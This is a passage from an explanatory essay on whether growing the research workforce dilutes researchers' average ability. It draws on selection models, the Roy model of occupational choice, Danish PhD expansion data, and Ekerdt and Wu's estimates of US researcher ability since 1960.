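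A research employer could face the same problem if early success brings money and reputation that inflate the rest of a candidate's record. Recruits with very good records might then be more able, on average, than those with spectacular ones, and lowering the hiring standard slightly would raise average ability. This can happen only if luck has a longer tail than ability. In the lognormal model, luck in the score follows a bell curve, so the effect never arises.

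### The share of the pool, not the headcount

Both models assume that the pool stays the same size while the workforce grows, but under their formulas, growth in step with the pool causes no dilution. In the power-law formula, the exponents on M and N sum to 1, so doubling both doubles total output and leaves average ability unchanged. The lognormal formula gives the same result because the cut-off z depends only on the share of the pool hired. This holds for any distribution and any selection accuracy, provided that the spread of ability in the pool stays the same.

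Machlup noted in a footnote that a supply curve for inventors in a growing labour force would have to be in percentage shares. In 2017, US employers hired about 2.4 times as large a share of the labour force for research as in 1960. If they had hired strictly in order of ability from the whole labour force, researchers' average ability would have fallen by 35 per cent with an α of 2, or by 25 per cent with an α of 3. The fall would match the 49 per cent that Ekerdt and Wu estimate by a different method if α were about 1.3.

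These figures depend heavily on how the pool is defined. If the pool is American college graduates, whose share working in research fell over the same period, the model with an α of 2 predicts that average ability rose by 23 per cent. This would be right only if the additional graduates were as able as those of 1960. If colleges were already selecting the ablest people in 1960, their expansion lowered the average ability of graduates, and the labour force is the better choice of pool.

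With a power law, doubling a field from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the pool has the same proportional effect on output as doubling it from 10 to 20 per cent. Newman calls distributions with this property scale-free. With a lognormal, a small field can expand with less dilution than a large one drawing on the same pool. For example, with perfect selection and a σ of 1, doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the pool raises output by 65 per cent, but doubling from 10 to 20 per cent raises it by only 45 per cent.

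An employer can also improve quality without hiring more people by widening the pool of candidates. If recruitment opens to a group that rules or customs had excluded, doubling the pool while N stays the same, total output rises by 41 per cent with an α of 2 and by 26 per cent with an α of 3. The new candidates replace weaker researchers at the bottom of the workforce.

The speed of expansion matters because the pool of potential researchers takes time to grow. Machlup distinguished a short run, in which laboratories can recruit only people already in work, from a long run, in which students can train for the new jobs. A crash programme therefore has to recruit a larger share of a smaller pool than a slower one would. If it takes researchers from universities, the total research workforce grows by less than the programme does.

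### When only the best result counts

So far we have added up everyone's output. In some kinds of research, such as the search for a drug or a faster algorithm, people use only the best result and discard the rest. Extra researchers then help by raising the chance of an exceptional result.

Suppose first that all researchers are equally able and that each result is a random draw from a power law with tail exponent k. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the best of K results grows in proportion to K^(1/k). Doubling the number of results doubles the best one if k is 1, and raises it by 41 per cent if k is 2 and 26 per cent if k is 3. Greater inequality among results (a lower k) therefore makes expansion more valuable, whereas in the earlier model greater inequality among researchers (a lower α) made it less valuable. The two formulas happen to agree when both exponents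 are 2.

We know little about k. Sornette and Zajdenweber estimated an exponent of about 1.5 for the revenues of the most successful films, which they used as a stand-in for the returns to research because both depend on talent, investment and luck. At that value, doubling the number of attempts would raise the best result by 59 per cent. The estimate is weak evidence about research because it comes from films, and only from the most successful ones.

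If the tail is thin, extra attempts achieve much less. Jones shows that for an exponential distribution, the best result grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so the best of 2,000 is about 9 per cent better than the best of 1,000. He also describes a way around this limit. If new ideas are combinations of existing ingredients, each additional ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, so the logarithm of that number rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, and the best result rises with it. This works only if researchers can evaluate all the new combinations.

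Jones tests the thin-tailed version against an earlier model by Kortum that has power-law draws. As the number of researchers grows, Kortum's model predicts that the yearly number of valuable new ideas stays constant, while the thin-tailed version predicts that it rises. Patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all increased substantially, which supports the thin-tailed version, although these counts can also rise because people patent and publish more readily.

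Dilution is more severe when only the best result counts. If a researcher's ability multiplies the quality of every result, someone with half the ability has (1/2)^k times the chance of producing a result above any given high level. If k is 2 and the laboratory of ten hires ten newcomers who are half as able, each newcomer counts as a quarter of an existing researcher, so the laboratory gains the equivalent of 2.5 people. Its total output rises by 50 per cent, but its best result improves by 12 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the newcomers had been equally able. There is a one in five chance that a newcomer produces the best result.

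The newcomers' chance of producing the best result depends on how much luck there is in research. The chance is one in three with a k of 1 and one in nine with a k of 3. If ability alone determined the quality of results, expansion would not improve the best result, because the best researcher would already be on the staff.

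## Why the next recruit is not always the next most able

Recruiters can choose only among people who apply. Some of the people who would be best at research become lawyers or managers, and others never consider research as a career. The next person hired as a workforce grows is therefore not necessarily the next most able person in the population.

### The Roy model

The economist Andrew Roy set out the standard model of occupational choice in 1951. In it, each person has a separate ability for each occupation and picks the occupation in which they would earn more. People therefore enter research if they are good at it relative to their alternatives, even if others would be better at it.

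Suppose five people are choosing between research and law. Researchers earn $20,000 for each result they produce. The last two columns of the table give earnings in law under two assumptions.

| Person | Results per year | Earnings in research | Earnings in law if all lawyers earn the same | Earnings in law if legal ability varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | $200,000 | $140,000 | $320,000 |
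| Ben | 8 | $160,000 | $140,000 | $220,000 |
| Carla | 6 | $120,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Dev | 4 | $80,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 |
| Eve | 2 | $40,000 | $140,000 | $20,000 |

If all lawyers earn the same, Ana and Ben become researchers and average nine results a year. If research pay then rises to $24,000 a result, Carla can earn $144,000 by producing six results a year, so she joins them and the average falls to eight. If legal ability varies widely, Ana and Ben practise law, while Dev and Eve become researchers and average three results a year. The same pay rise attracts Carla, but the average rises to four.

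Economists call selection into research positive when the people who enter are on average better at research than those who don't, and negative when they are worse. If people choose between research and law, and ability in each is lognormally distributed, marginal entrants lower the average research ability of researchers under positive selection and raise it under negative selection. Selection is negative only if the two abilities are closely correlated and legal ability varies more than research ability. For example, if the logarithm of legal ability has twice the standard deviation of the logarithm of research ability, selection is negative only when the correlation between the logarithms is above 0.5.

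The lognormal formula for recruiting with an imperfect score also applies here if relative advantage in research replaces the score. Suppose ability in research and ability in the other occupation vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. Relative advantage then has a correlation of 0.5 with research ability, so expanding research from 1 to 2 per cent of the pool raises output by 77 per cent (with a σ of 1), the same as for a recruiter with a selection accuracy of 0.5. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.9, the increase is about 90 per cent. When the same talents matter in both occupations, people's choice of occupation is only weakly related to their research ability, so expansion dilutes quality less.

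### Higher pay and earlier exposure

*Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) applied a model of this kind to American inventors, defined as people who had applied for or received a patent. The researchers linked tax returns to patent records from 1996 to 2014, which gave them data on about 1.2 million inventors. Between the ages of 40 and 50, the median inventor earned $114,000 a year, while the top 1 per cent each earned more than $1.6 million and together received over 22 per cent of all inventors' income. Inventors with highly cited patents earned much more than others, so the model treats income as a measure of the value of an inventor's work.

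The model assumes that everyone would earn the same outside invention, so people who have considered becoming inventors enter in order of ability, with the most able first. Ability follows a power law with an α of 1.26, the value that fits inventors' incomes. In a simulation, a 40 per cent tax on inventors' earnings reduced the number of inventors by 48 per cent but total innovation by only 12.5 per cent, so those who left were, on average, less than a sixth as productive as those who stayed. Higher pay attracts mostly low-impact inventors, because potential stars would already earn far more from inventing than from anything else.

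These numbers depend heavily on using income to measure ability, and incomes can differ much more than abilities do. If α were 2.3, the value implied by scientists' citations, the same tax would reduce the number of inventors by 69 per cent and innovation by 49 per cent under the model's formulas. The people who left would be about 42 per cent as productive as those who stayed.

People may also not know how good they will be at a career when they choose it, since inventors tend to make their most cited discoveries in their mid-forties. Bell and colleagues therefore tried a version of their model in which luck accounts for 90 per cent of the skewness in earnings. The marginal entrant in that version is about 70 per cent as able as the average inventor, compared with 21 per cent when ability explains all the skewness. Higher pay still adds little innovation if people dislike risk, because few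 of them choose a career for slightly higher earnings in the unlikely event of great success. The 40 per cent tax then reduces innovation by only 9.4 per cent, compared with 70.5 per cent if people cared only about their average earnings.

In the model, people who are never exposed to invention never consider it as a career, and exposure is unrelated to ability. If the share of people exposed rises from 10 to 20 per cent, both the number of inventors and total innovation double, because the new inventors include the same proportion of star inventors as the existing inventors.

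Earlier work by the same team supports parts of this account. Children whose families moved to areas with many inventors were more likely to become inventors. Girls were more likely to invent in a given field if more women in their area did so, but the number of male inventors made no difference. The team also found that inventors who were women, minorities or from poor families had patents no better than average. Their patents should have been better if high barriers had kept out all but the best people in these groups, which suggests that the missing inventors would have been about as good as the existing ones.

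The policy predictions come from the model, and Bell and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for them. *Taxation and Innovation in the 20th Century*, a 2018 study by Akcigit and coauthors, seems to contradict the prediction about pay. The online post *tax cuts and innovation* says the study found that taxes are a huge drag on innovation. The prediction and the study could both be right, because taxes may also affect how hard inventors work, where they live and what their employers do. Bell and colleagues add that such studies measure short-run responses, whereas career choices take longer to change.

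### Able people who never enter research

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, lets researchers compare teenagers' mathematical talent across countries. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. Contestants solve six problems for a maximum of 42 points. Each additional point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a mathematics PhD and with 2.6 per cent more publications. Gold medallists who earned a PhD were fifty times as likely as PhD graduates of the top ten programmes to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

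Among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics PhD than those from high-income countries. They also produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Contestants from middle-income countries trailed by less. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if all contestants had produced as much as those from high-income countries with the same scores, the group would have had 10 per cent more publications and 17 per cent more citations.

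Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the same score or entered mainly to win a university place. Other careers may have paid them better. Agarwal and Gaule could not determine how much each of these mattered compared with poor universities and a lack of money. They found no sign that medallists from low-income countries had moved into other academic fields or prominent industry jobs instead, but some may have done valuable work elsewhere.

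The contest also misses people whose talent nobody noticed when they were teenagers. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but supplied 48 per cent of contestants and 64 per cent of gold medallists. If even some of this gap reflects missed opportunities, some people outside research would be better at it than many current researchers.

### How well recruiters can see talent

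Strong applicants are useful only if recruiters can recognize them. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a theoretical paper about the academic job market, argues that committees admitting PhD students in economics lack reliable early signs of research potential. It cites a 2014 study by Conley and Önder, which found that six years after their PhDs, the median Harvard graduate had published the equivalent of 0.04 articles in the *American Economic Review* and the median MIT graduate 0.07.

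Research output is so unequal that a committee could pick the best candidates available and still find that most of them publish little. A low median output therefore does not show that selection failed. A better test is whether the applicants whom committees ranked higher went on to publish more.

*Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) calls the admissions committee's rankings of applicants to MIT's economics PhD programme "a remarkably strong predictor of long-run research success". The sample, described in a separate data appendix (Angrist, Diederichs and colleagues, 2026), has 3,766 applicants from 16 years between 1996 and 2019. In most years it covers only the 190 to 200 highest-rated applicants, so the rankings were useful even for distinguishing between strong candidates.

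Grove and Wu (2007), in *The Search for Economics Talent*, followed 344 people who applied to a top-five economics programme in 1989. Two committee members scored most applications. Among applicants who later completed a PhD there or elsewhere, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publishing at least one article within 17 years, and a 9-point higher chance of publishing in one of four leading journals. If publishing depends on an underlying productivity that follows a bell curve, these effects imply a selection accuracy of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Accuracy should be higher across all potential researchers, who vary more than people who apply to a top programme and finish a PhD.

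The committee was much worse at judging applicants educated outside the United States. Among applicants with the same rating and similar applications, those educated abroad were 17 percentage points more likely than those educated in America to publish in a leading journal. Grove and Wu attribute this to a lack of familiar signals, such as letters from well-known economists. A department that admitted applicants strictly in order of rating would therefore have passed over some of the better candidates.

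Another study found weaker evidence that rankings are informative. According to Inside Higher Ed, Athey and coauthors found that admissions committee rankings predicted first-year grades and PhD completion but not job placement. A first job measures research ability less directly than later publications do. Also, only admitted students have first-year grades, so their rankings probably varied little.

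### Which kinds of expansion dilute most

Raising pay should usually dilute average ability the most, because it attracts people who had found other work slightly more rewarding. This assumes that people know their own research ability fairly well and that the most able people do not earn much more elsewhere. If other careers attract the most able people, as law does in the example where legal ability varies widely, higher research pay would raise average ability. If the number of posts is fixed, higher pay just gives recruiters more applicants to choose from.

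When a government funds more PhD places, as Denmark's did, universities can admit people they would otherwise have rejected. In the lognormal model, with a selection accuracy of 0.4 and a σ of 1, the second 1 per cent of the pool to be hired is on average 82 per cent as able as the first. If higher pay drew people in strictly in order of research ability, the figure would be 58 per cent. Adding places should therefore lower average ability less than raising pay does, if people know their own ability better than committees can judge it.

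Evidence from leading economics programmes also suggests that adding places dilutes quality only mildly. *Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) found that students' total research output seems to grow in proportion to enrolment. This finding would overstate the effect of adding places if departments admit more students when they have better applicants.

A place at an elite school may also make students more productive. Angrist and colleagues estimate that graduates of eight elite schools produce 60 to 75 per cent more research, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American schools. An additional elite place could therefore increase output even if it goes to someone who would otherwise have studied elsewhere and the research workforce doesn't grow.

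Widening access should lower average ability less than other ways of expanding the workforce. The average stays the same if the new entrants are as able as existing researchers, and rises if they include exceptional people whom employers had overlooked. But recruiters may struggle to judge candidates from unfamiliar backgrounds, as the economics committee did. Reaching people in childhood is also slow, because if a programme introduced ten-year-olds to invention, their most cited work would come about 35 years later.

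## What records of enlarged PhD cohorts show

Researchers can test for dilution by comparing people who took a PhD before an expansion with people who took one after it. Economists and sociologists have done this with test scores, patents and publications. Publications are the hardest to interpret because the two groups worked at different times.

### Age, cohort and calendar year

If people who finished a PhD in 1990 published three papers each in their first five years, and people who finished in 2000 published four, the later group may be more able, or publishing may have become easier for everyone. Comparing both groups' output in 2005 rules out the second explanation. But by then the earlier group is 15 years past the PhD and the later group only five, so a difference in output could reflect experience as well as ability.

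Collecting more data does not solve this, because a scientist's PhD year and the years since their PhD always add up to the calendar year. Suppose the logarithm of output depends on all three in straight lines:

log output = a × (years since PhD) + c × (PhD year) + p × (calendar year)

Replacing the calendar year with the sum of the other two gives:

log output = (a + p) × (years since PhD) + (c + p) × (PhD year)

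We can estimate only the two sums, not the separate effects within them. If each year's graduates publish 1 per cent more than the previous year's did at the same career stage, the graduates may be improving by 1 per cent a year under constant conditions. Or they may be getting worse by 1 per cent a year while publishing gets 2 per cent easier each year. In the second case, graduates would be 18 per cent less able after 20 years, even though they published more.

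Publishing conditions can change substantially over time. Önder and Schweitzer, in *Catching Up or Falling Behind*, found that economists with PhDs from German-speaking countries had an average of 0.5 coauthors per paper in 1995 and 1.4 in 2014. If each paper took the same total work, that change alone would make everyone's publication list 60 per cent longer. Later papers also tend to cite more work, which inflates citation counts. Competition for posts has the opposite effect, because able graduates who can't find research jobs publish little.

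Only the straight-line trends cannot be separated. If ability dropped suddenly among people who graduated in 2003, their output would be low in 2004, one year after the PhD, and in 2008, five years after it, while earlier graduates would be unaffected. A change in publishing conditions would affect every cohort in the same year. A sudden expansion, or one that later reverses, is therefore a much better test than steady growth.

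Levin and Stephan (1991) followed the same scientists over time, using a survey of doctorate holders and an index of publications. They found that productivity changed with age in five of the six fields they studied, with particle physics the exception. They also found little support for the idea that the most recently trained scientists publish the most. This is weak evidence about dilution, since better training could have hidden a fall in ability. Following the same people also does not fully separate the effects of age from those of the calendar year, because both advance together.

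The typical career pattern can also change between cohorts. According to Önder and Schweitzer, Rauber and Ursprung found in *Life Cycle and Cohort Productivity in Academic Economic Research* that German academic economists who graduated from the late 1980s onwards published more and more at first and then less, while earlier graduates' output was steadier. Six years after their PhDs, the later group could therefore look more productive than the earlier one had at the same stage, even if both produced the same amount over a lifetime.

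### The Danish expansion

Denmark provides better evidence because most of its male students took an intelligence test before starting a PhD. About 1,200 people a year began PhDs there in the years up to 2002. The government then required universities to admit more, particularly in science, technology, health and computing, and the annual intake reached about 2,400 in 2012.

Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024), in *Tapping into Talent*, linked enrolment records to scores from the test that Danish men take at about 18 for military conscription. The scores covered roughly 500,000 men and went back to 1995. Before the expansion, the average PhD entrant was at the 83rd percentile for IQ. Over the next ten years, that average fell by about 6 percentile points.

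The timing suggests that the expansion caused the decline. Entrants' average IQ showed no clear trend between 1996 and 2003, but from 2001 to 2012 it fell by 0.59 percentile points a year (standard error 0.13). These trends come from three-year moving averages, which make the decline look smoother and more certain than the yearly figures would.

If IQ follows a bell curve, a fall from the 83rd to the 77th percentile is roughly 3 to 5 IQ points, depending on how much entrants differ from one another. If half of the enlarged intake was as able as before, the other half, the marginal entrants, averaged around the 71st percentile, which is below earlier PhD students but well above the average Dane.

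Denmark still had very able people outside its PhD programmes. Only 6 to 7 per cent of men in the top percentile for IQ ever started a PhD, compared with about 0.5 per cent at the median. Even among men in the top percentile whose fathers were in the richest 5 per cent, about 90 per cent never enrolled. The added places went to somewhat weaker students because most of the ablest men did something else, which is consistent with the Roy model.

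Akcigit and colleagues also matched PhD students to European patents. Total patenting by each year's entrants increased after the expansion, mainly because there were more of them, while the average PhD student patented less. Dilution would produce both results. But the data end in 2013 and a Danish PhD takes about three years, so the comparison covers only the start of the later students' careers. Someone who enrolled in 2009, for example, had only about a year to patent after graduating.

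The IQ scores leave out women, and presumably most students who grew up abroad. If the expansion drew in many able students from either group, average ability fell by less than the men's scores suggest. IQ is also a noisy measure of research ability, although among men with the same level of education, those with higher scores were more likely to patent.

### What the fall in IQ implies for total output

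The number of entrants doubled, so their total ability would have fallen only if average ability had more than halved. To estimate how far average ability fell, we need to know how much more research a person at the 83rd percentile produces than a person at the 77th.

Akcigit and colleagues built a model in which research ability follows a power law with a tail exponent of 2.217, and each researcher's output is proportional to their ability. In the model, universities set a minimum ability and admit everyone above it who wants a PhD and can afford one. Above that minimum, wanting a PhD and being able to afford one do not depend on ability, so entrants are spread evenly across the remaining percentiles. If the average entrant is at the 83rd percentile, the minimum must be at the 66th.

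The following estimates are original calculations from these assumptions. When the intake doubles and entrants' average falls to the 77th percentile, the minimum falls to the 54th and entrants' average ability falls by 13 per cent. The doubled intake then has about 75 per cent more ability in total, so the added entrants are on average about three quarters as able as the original ones.

The tail exponent comes from the incomes of PhD graduates, which have a standard deviation 1.44 times their mean. Incomes may exaggerate differences in ability. Scientists' paper counts imply an exponent of 3.3, and with that value average ability would fall by only 9 per cent and the total would rise by 82 per cent.

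Besides adding places, Denmark subsidized research by firms and gave grants to PhD students, and in the model both policies attract abler applicants. Doubling the number of places alone would have lowered the minimum to the 32nd percentile and put the average entrant at the 66th. Average ability would have fallen by 27 per cent, and total ability would have risen by 46 per cent. According to the model, the fall of 6 percentile points therefore greatly understates the effect of adding places alone.

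The model probably exaggerates that effect because it assumes universities can rank applicants perfectly. With a strict cutoff at the 66th percentile, no one at the median would have enrolled before the expansion, and everyone above the cutoff would have had the same chance of enrolling. In the data, the chance of enrolling rises gradually with IQ. When selection is less accurate, expansion dilutes quality less.

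### Education subsidies, research subsidies and extra places

Akcigit and colleagues used the model to compare three ways of spending the same amount, about 0.25 per cent of GDP. The middle column gives the long-run change in the economy's growth rate.

| Policy | Rise in the growth rate | Average IQ percentile of PhD entrants |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 0% | 83 |
| More PhD places | 3.8% | 78 |
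| Research subsidies | 6.4% | 84 |
| Education subsidies | 9.6% | 87 |

The percentages are relative to a growth rate of 1 per cent a year, so even education subsidies raise growth only to about 1.1 per cent.

In the model, education subsidies do best because many able people want to do a PhD but cannot afford one. These people make up about 2 per cent of the population, twice the number of existing researchers. When a subsidy lets them apply, universities can fill the same number of places with better students.

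Research subsidies pay for laboratory equipment and raise researchers' incomes, which attracts able people from other work. If equipment played no part in research, these subsidies would raise the growth rate by only 3.9 per cent, almost exactly as much as adding places would. Their advantage over adding places therefore depends almost entirely on equipment.

Adding places becomes worthwhile when the budget is large enough to have used up the better options. In the model, a budget below 0.6 per cent of GDP is best spent entirely on education subsidies. The best split of a budget of 2 per cent of GDP is 46 per cent on research subsidies, 35 per cent on education subsidies and 19 per cent on new places. Research subsidies have the largest effect at first, because existing researchers can buy equipment straight away, and education subsidies take about nine years to overtake them.

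The top ranking of education subsidies depends on whether a lack of money keeps able people out of PhDs. In the Danish data, men with richer fathers were more likely to start a PhD than other men with the same IQ, even after controlling for whether their parents had PhDs. PhD students also earned 26 per cent less than comparable people in work, which is harder to accept without family support. But sons of poorer fathers may instead have known fewer researchers, like the American children who were never exposed to invention, in which case grants would do much less than the model predicts. If everyone could already afford a PhD, education subsidies would have no effect in the model.

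To check the model, Akcigit and colleagues ran it with Denmark's actual mix of policies, and it correctly predicted a fall of 6 percentile points in entrants' IQ. This supports the model's estimate of the combined effect but does not confirm the ranking, because many combinations of a large loss from extra places and a large gain from subsidies would produce the same fall.

### Economists trained in German-speaking countries

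Records of economics PhDs in Germany, Austria and Switzerland seem to contradict the Danish evidence. Önder and Schweitzer obtained lists of 1,718 graduates from 11 leading departments and searched for their articles in peer-reviewed journals. The number of graduates rose from 76 in 1991 to 132 in 2008. The share who published at least one article within six years of graduating rose from 18 to 46 per cent, and the share with at least three rose from 9 to 29 per cent.

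To measure quality, they weighted each article by the standing of its journal and split the credit equally among coauthors. A single-author article in the *American Economic Review* counts as 1, and one in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* counts as 0.107. The last column of this table, calculated from their figures, includes graduates who published nothing.

| Graduation years | PhDs | Share who published | Weighted output per publishing PhD | Weighted output per PhD |
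|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1996 | 541 | 24% | 0.239 | 0.057 |
| 1997–2002 | 555 | 33% | 0.160 | 0.052 |
| 2003–2008 | 622 | 43% | 0.197 | 0.085 |

Among graduates who published, the difference in the quality of their work between the first and last groups is within the margin of error. But many more graduates published, so weighted output per PhD rose by about 48 per cent between those groups, which on its face suggests the opposite of dilution.

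Changes in how universities trained and rewarded economists could explain most of the increase. Doctoral students used to write a single monograph, but most departments began to accept a collection of papers intended for journals. Universities also created assistant professorships and started to judge researchers by their articles in international journals. A graduate of 1991 who published nothing may therefore have been as able as a graduate of 2008 with two papers. Önder and Schweitzer note that output fell among later graduates of North American departments, and suggest that the reforms may have prevented a similar fall.

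These departments also expanded less than the totals suggest. The records for Bern begin in 1997 and those for Heidelberg in 2003. Without Heidelberg's 99 graduates, the last group would have had 523 members, fewer than the first. The departments with complete records therefore produced no more PhDs in 2003–2008 than in 1991–1996, so the increase in publishing is weak evidence about the effects of expansion.

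Comparing neighbouring years reduces the influence of slow changes in publishing. The smallest group, 57 people, graduated in 2002, and 37 per cent of them published. The figure was 35 per cent for the 89 graduates of 2001 and 45 per cent for the 84 graduates of 2003. Small groups do not seem to have been better, though with so few people only a large difference would be visible.

The number of graduates with the highest output did not grow. About 13 of the 1991–1996 graduates had a weighted output of at least 1 after six years. At most 13 of the 2003–2008 graduates did, although the number who published had roughly doubled, from 130 to 269. This fits Price's expectation that the number of outstanding scientists grows more slowly than the total. But leading journals publish a limited number of articles, and these economists were competing with the rest of the world for space. Later graduates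 also collaborated more, which reduced their scores because credit was divided between coauthors.

### American evidence from growth and decline

American universities expanded rapidly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and the number of American citizens earning doctorates later declined. Lindsey Harmon's 1965 report for the National Academy of Sciences, *High School Ability Patterns*, is an early source on the ability of PhD holders. The blog post *What did a high school record tell about a PhD holder* (2015) describes it as a study of the school aptitude and achievement of people who earned doctorates between 1959 and 1962. Many of them must have started graduate school before Sputnik, so their records are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about the effects of the expansion that followed.

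Ehrenberg (1991), in *Decisions to Undertake and Complete Doctoral Study*, reviewed evidence on whether the quality of doctoral students had declined. Some of it suggested a large loss of talent. Among Harvard students who graduated with highest honours (roughly the top 5 per cent), the proportion who went on to graduate school in the arts and sciences fell from 77 per cent in 1964 to 25 per cent in 1981.

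National test scores did not show the same decline. One study compared the college entrance scores of people who received doctorates in 1966, 1971, 1976 and 1981 with those of people who received degrees in law, medicine or business. Doctoral graduates' scores did not fall relative to the other groups', even during the late 1960s, when the number of doctorates was still growing quickly. Their ability could still have fallen if the other groups' ability fell equally. From 1976 to 1987, the scores of people planning doctoral study fell by less than a point a year on the verbal part of the graduate entrance test and rose by more than three points a year on the quantitative part, but these scores include foreign applicants.

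Even if expansion lowers quality, contraction raises it only when universities cut places and keep the best applicants. In the 1970s, at least in the humanities and social sciences, 20 leading institutions received fewer applications and accepted a larger share of them. Students seem to have been turning away from doctoral study, and a workforce that shrinks for this reason may lose its most able members first.

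*Little science, big science revisited* gives clearer evidence, because the proportion of new physics assistant professors whose work was cited stayed roughly constant while hiring rose sharply and then fell. Cole and Meyer counted citations from the first three years after each appointment, so earlier recruits had no extra time to collect them. A steady trend in citation habits could not have hidden both a fall in quality during the growth and a recovery afterwards. But departments had already selected these assistant professors. If the weaker new PhDs failed to get these jobs, the quality of physics graduates as a whole could have fallen without affecting the result.

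### Whether the extra PhDs matter

Even if quality holds up, some economists doubt that more doctorates would produce much more research. In *Should Policies Be Pursued to Increase the Flow of New Doctorates?*, Ehrenberg (1991) expected a shortage of doctorates to reduce total research only slightly, because it would mainly affect colleges that do little research. The top 200 American institutions accounted for 97 per cent of university research spending, and graduates of ten programmes made up 65 per cent of the people who wrote for the *American Economic Review* between 1960 and 1972. The same reasoning applies to an expansion.

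Where researchers work does not reliably show what would happen if there were fewer of them. As Ehrenberg acknowledges, leading universities would have to hire less able people if the supply shrank, and average quality would fall almost everywhere. Many good researchers also come from less famous departments. In figures that Önder and Schweitzer reproduce from an earlier study, the top 1 per cent of economics graduates from North American departments outside the leading thirty had a weighted output of at least 1.05 after six years, while four fifths of Harvard's graduates had 0.71 or less. Closing the less prestigious programmes would therefore exclude some researchers who were better than most Harvard graduates, unless other universities admitted them.

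### Separating weaker entrants from harder conditions

The Danish IQ scores can identify a change in who enters research, because a PhD can't affect a test taken years earlier. They don't explain why the average student patented less. Weaker students would reduce patenting, but so would busier supervisors, less equipment per student or a shortage of research jobs.

Comparing people with the same IQ who enrolled before and after the expansion would help separate these explanations. If both groups patented equally often at the same career stage, the change in who enrolled would explain the fall in average patenting. If the later students patented less, conditions had probably worsened, or they were weaker in ways that IQ does not measure. Because Denmark aimed the expansion at particular subjects, researchers could also check whether patenting per student fell most in the fields that grew fastest.

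Estimates of the total gain also have to allow for what the extra students would otherwise have done. In Denmark, 9.8 per cent of PhD graduates have a patent, compared with 0.7 per cent of people whose highest qualification is a college degree. Much of that gap may exist because more able, research-minded people choose to do PhDs. Some marginal entrants would have become engineers in industry and patented inventions anyway, so an expansion that increases the total ability in PhD programmes by 75 per cent increases the country's research by a smaller percentage.

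## Estimating the change in average ability of United States researchers since 1960

The United States has no records of researchers' ability comparable to Denmark's conscription tests, so Ekerdt and Wu estimated ability from pay. If employers pay people roughly in proportion to what they produce, the earnings of researchers who nearly chose another career show how marginal entrants compare with other researchers.

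### Counting researchers and measuring their pay

The National Survey of College Graduates, which began in 1993, asks people for their occupation and their main activity at work. The second question matters because many scientists and engineers do no research. In a third of science and engineering occupations, fewer than 40 per cent of graduates gave research or development as their main activity.

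For earlier decades, Ekerdt and Wu used the census, which records occupations but not activities. They multiplied the number of graduates in each occupation by the share of researchers in that occupation in the survey. For example, if a census counted 10,000 graduates working as chemists and 60 per cent of the chemists in the survey did research, they would count 6,000 researchers. They used similar weights to estimate the average and spread of researchers' earnings.

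This assumes that we can infer from recent surveys how many chemists did research in 1960. The November 2024 draft extends each occupation's recent trend backwards, while the July 2026 supplement holds its share constant. The shares changed little between 2003 and 2021, but we can't confirm from any survey that they were also stable in the 1960s.

Pay became more unequal between 1960 and 2017. The November 2024 draft reports that the variance of log earnings, a standard measure of inequality, rose by 0.21 among researchers and 0.24 among other graduates. The Ekerdt and Wu supplement attributes almost all of the increase to widening gaps within occupations, so the growth of a few well-paid occupations explains little of it.

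### What people who change jobs reveal

The survey interviewed some of the same people in 2010, 2013 and 2015. Ekerdt and Wu assume that those who moved into or out of research between interviews had been close to the margin, meaning they had only a weak reason to prefer their old job.

About 24 per cent of researchers left research between one interview and the next, and 3.5 per cent of other graduates entered it. Before switching, those who left research had earned about 8 per cent less than researchers who stayed, and those who entered had earned about 20 per cent more than graduates who stayed in other work.

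The first gap suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one, so selection into research is positive. The second suggests that people on the margin are better than average at other graduate work. Both can be true in the Roy model if the two abilities are closely correlated and research ability varies more than ability in other graduate work. Ekerdt and Wu estimate the correlation at 0.96.

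The pattern is the same among people aged 35 or under, and after adjusting for age, sex and race. It also appears in the Current Population Survey, a separate household survey, where people leaving science and engineering occupations earned about 15 per cent less than those who stayed. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, also found that more able authors have longer publishing careers.

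Low pay before leaving may also reflect bad luck. A capable researcher whose project has just failed might earn less for a year and then leave.

### From pay to average ability

In the model, each person has a general ability, useful in any graduate job, and separate abilities for research and for other graduate work. People go to college if their general ability is high enough, and graduates then choose between research and other work. Ekerdt and Wu searched for the spread of abilities that best reproduced the numbers of graduates and researchers, the rise in pay inequality and the pay of people who changed jobs.

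The result depends mostly on how much people differ in general ability. If they differ greatly, the people a college expansion brings in are much less able than existing graduates, and their arrival makes graduates' pay much more unequal. Because pay inequality rose substantially, the model's estimate of the differences in general ability is large, and therefore so is its estimate of the fall in average ability.

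Ekerdt and Wu estimate in their November 2024 draft that researchers' average ability fell by 48.9 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The expansion of college education alone would have caused a larger fall. Selection among graduates slightly offset it, because a smaller share of them became researchers and those who did were better suited to research. The model holds the distribution of talent in the population fixed, so the estimate covers only changes in who enters research, not any gains in everyone's productivity from better schools or health.

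Ekerdt and Wu's May 2024 draft put the fall in average ability at 60 per cent. The paper is now forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, and its July 2026 supplement gives a fall of 52.6 per cent between 1960 and 2021. When Ekerdt and Wu repeated the estimate on 1,000 random resamples of their data, nearly all the results were within a few percentage points of that figure. This range reflects only sampling error, so the 11-point change between the two 2024 drafts, which cover the same years, is a better guide to the real uncertainty.

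### Transitional and permanent diminishing returns

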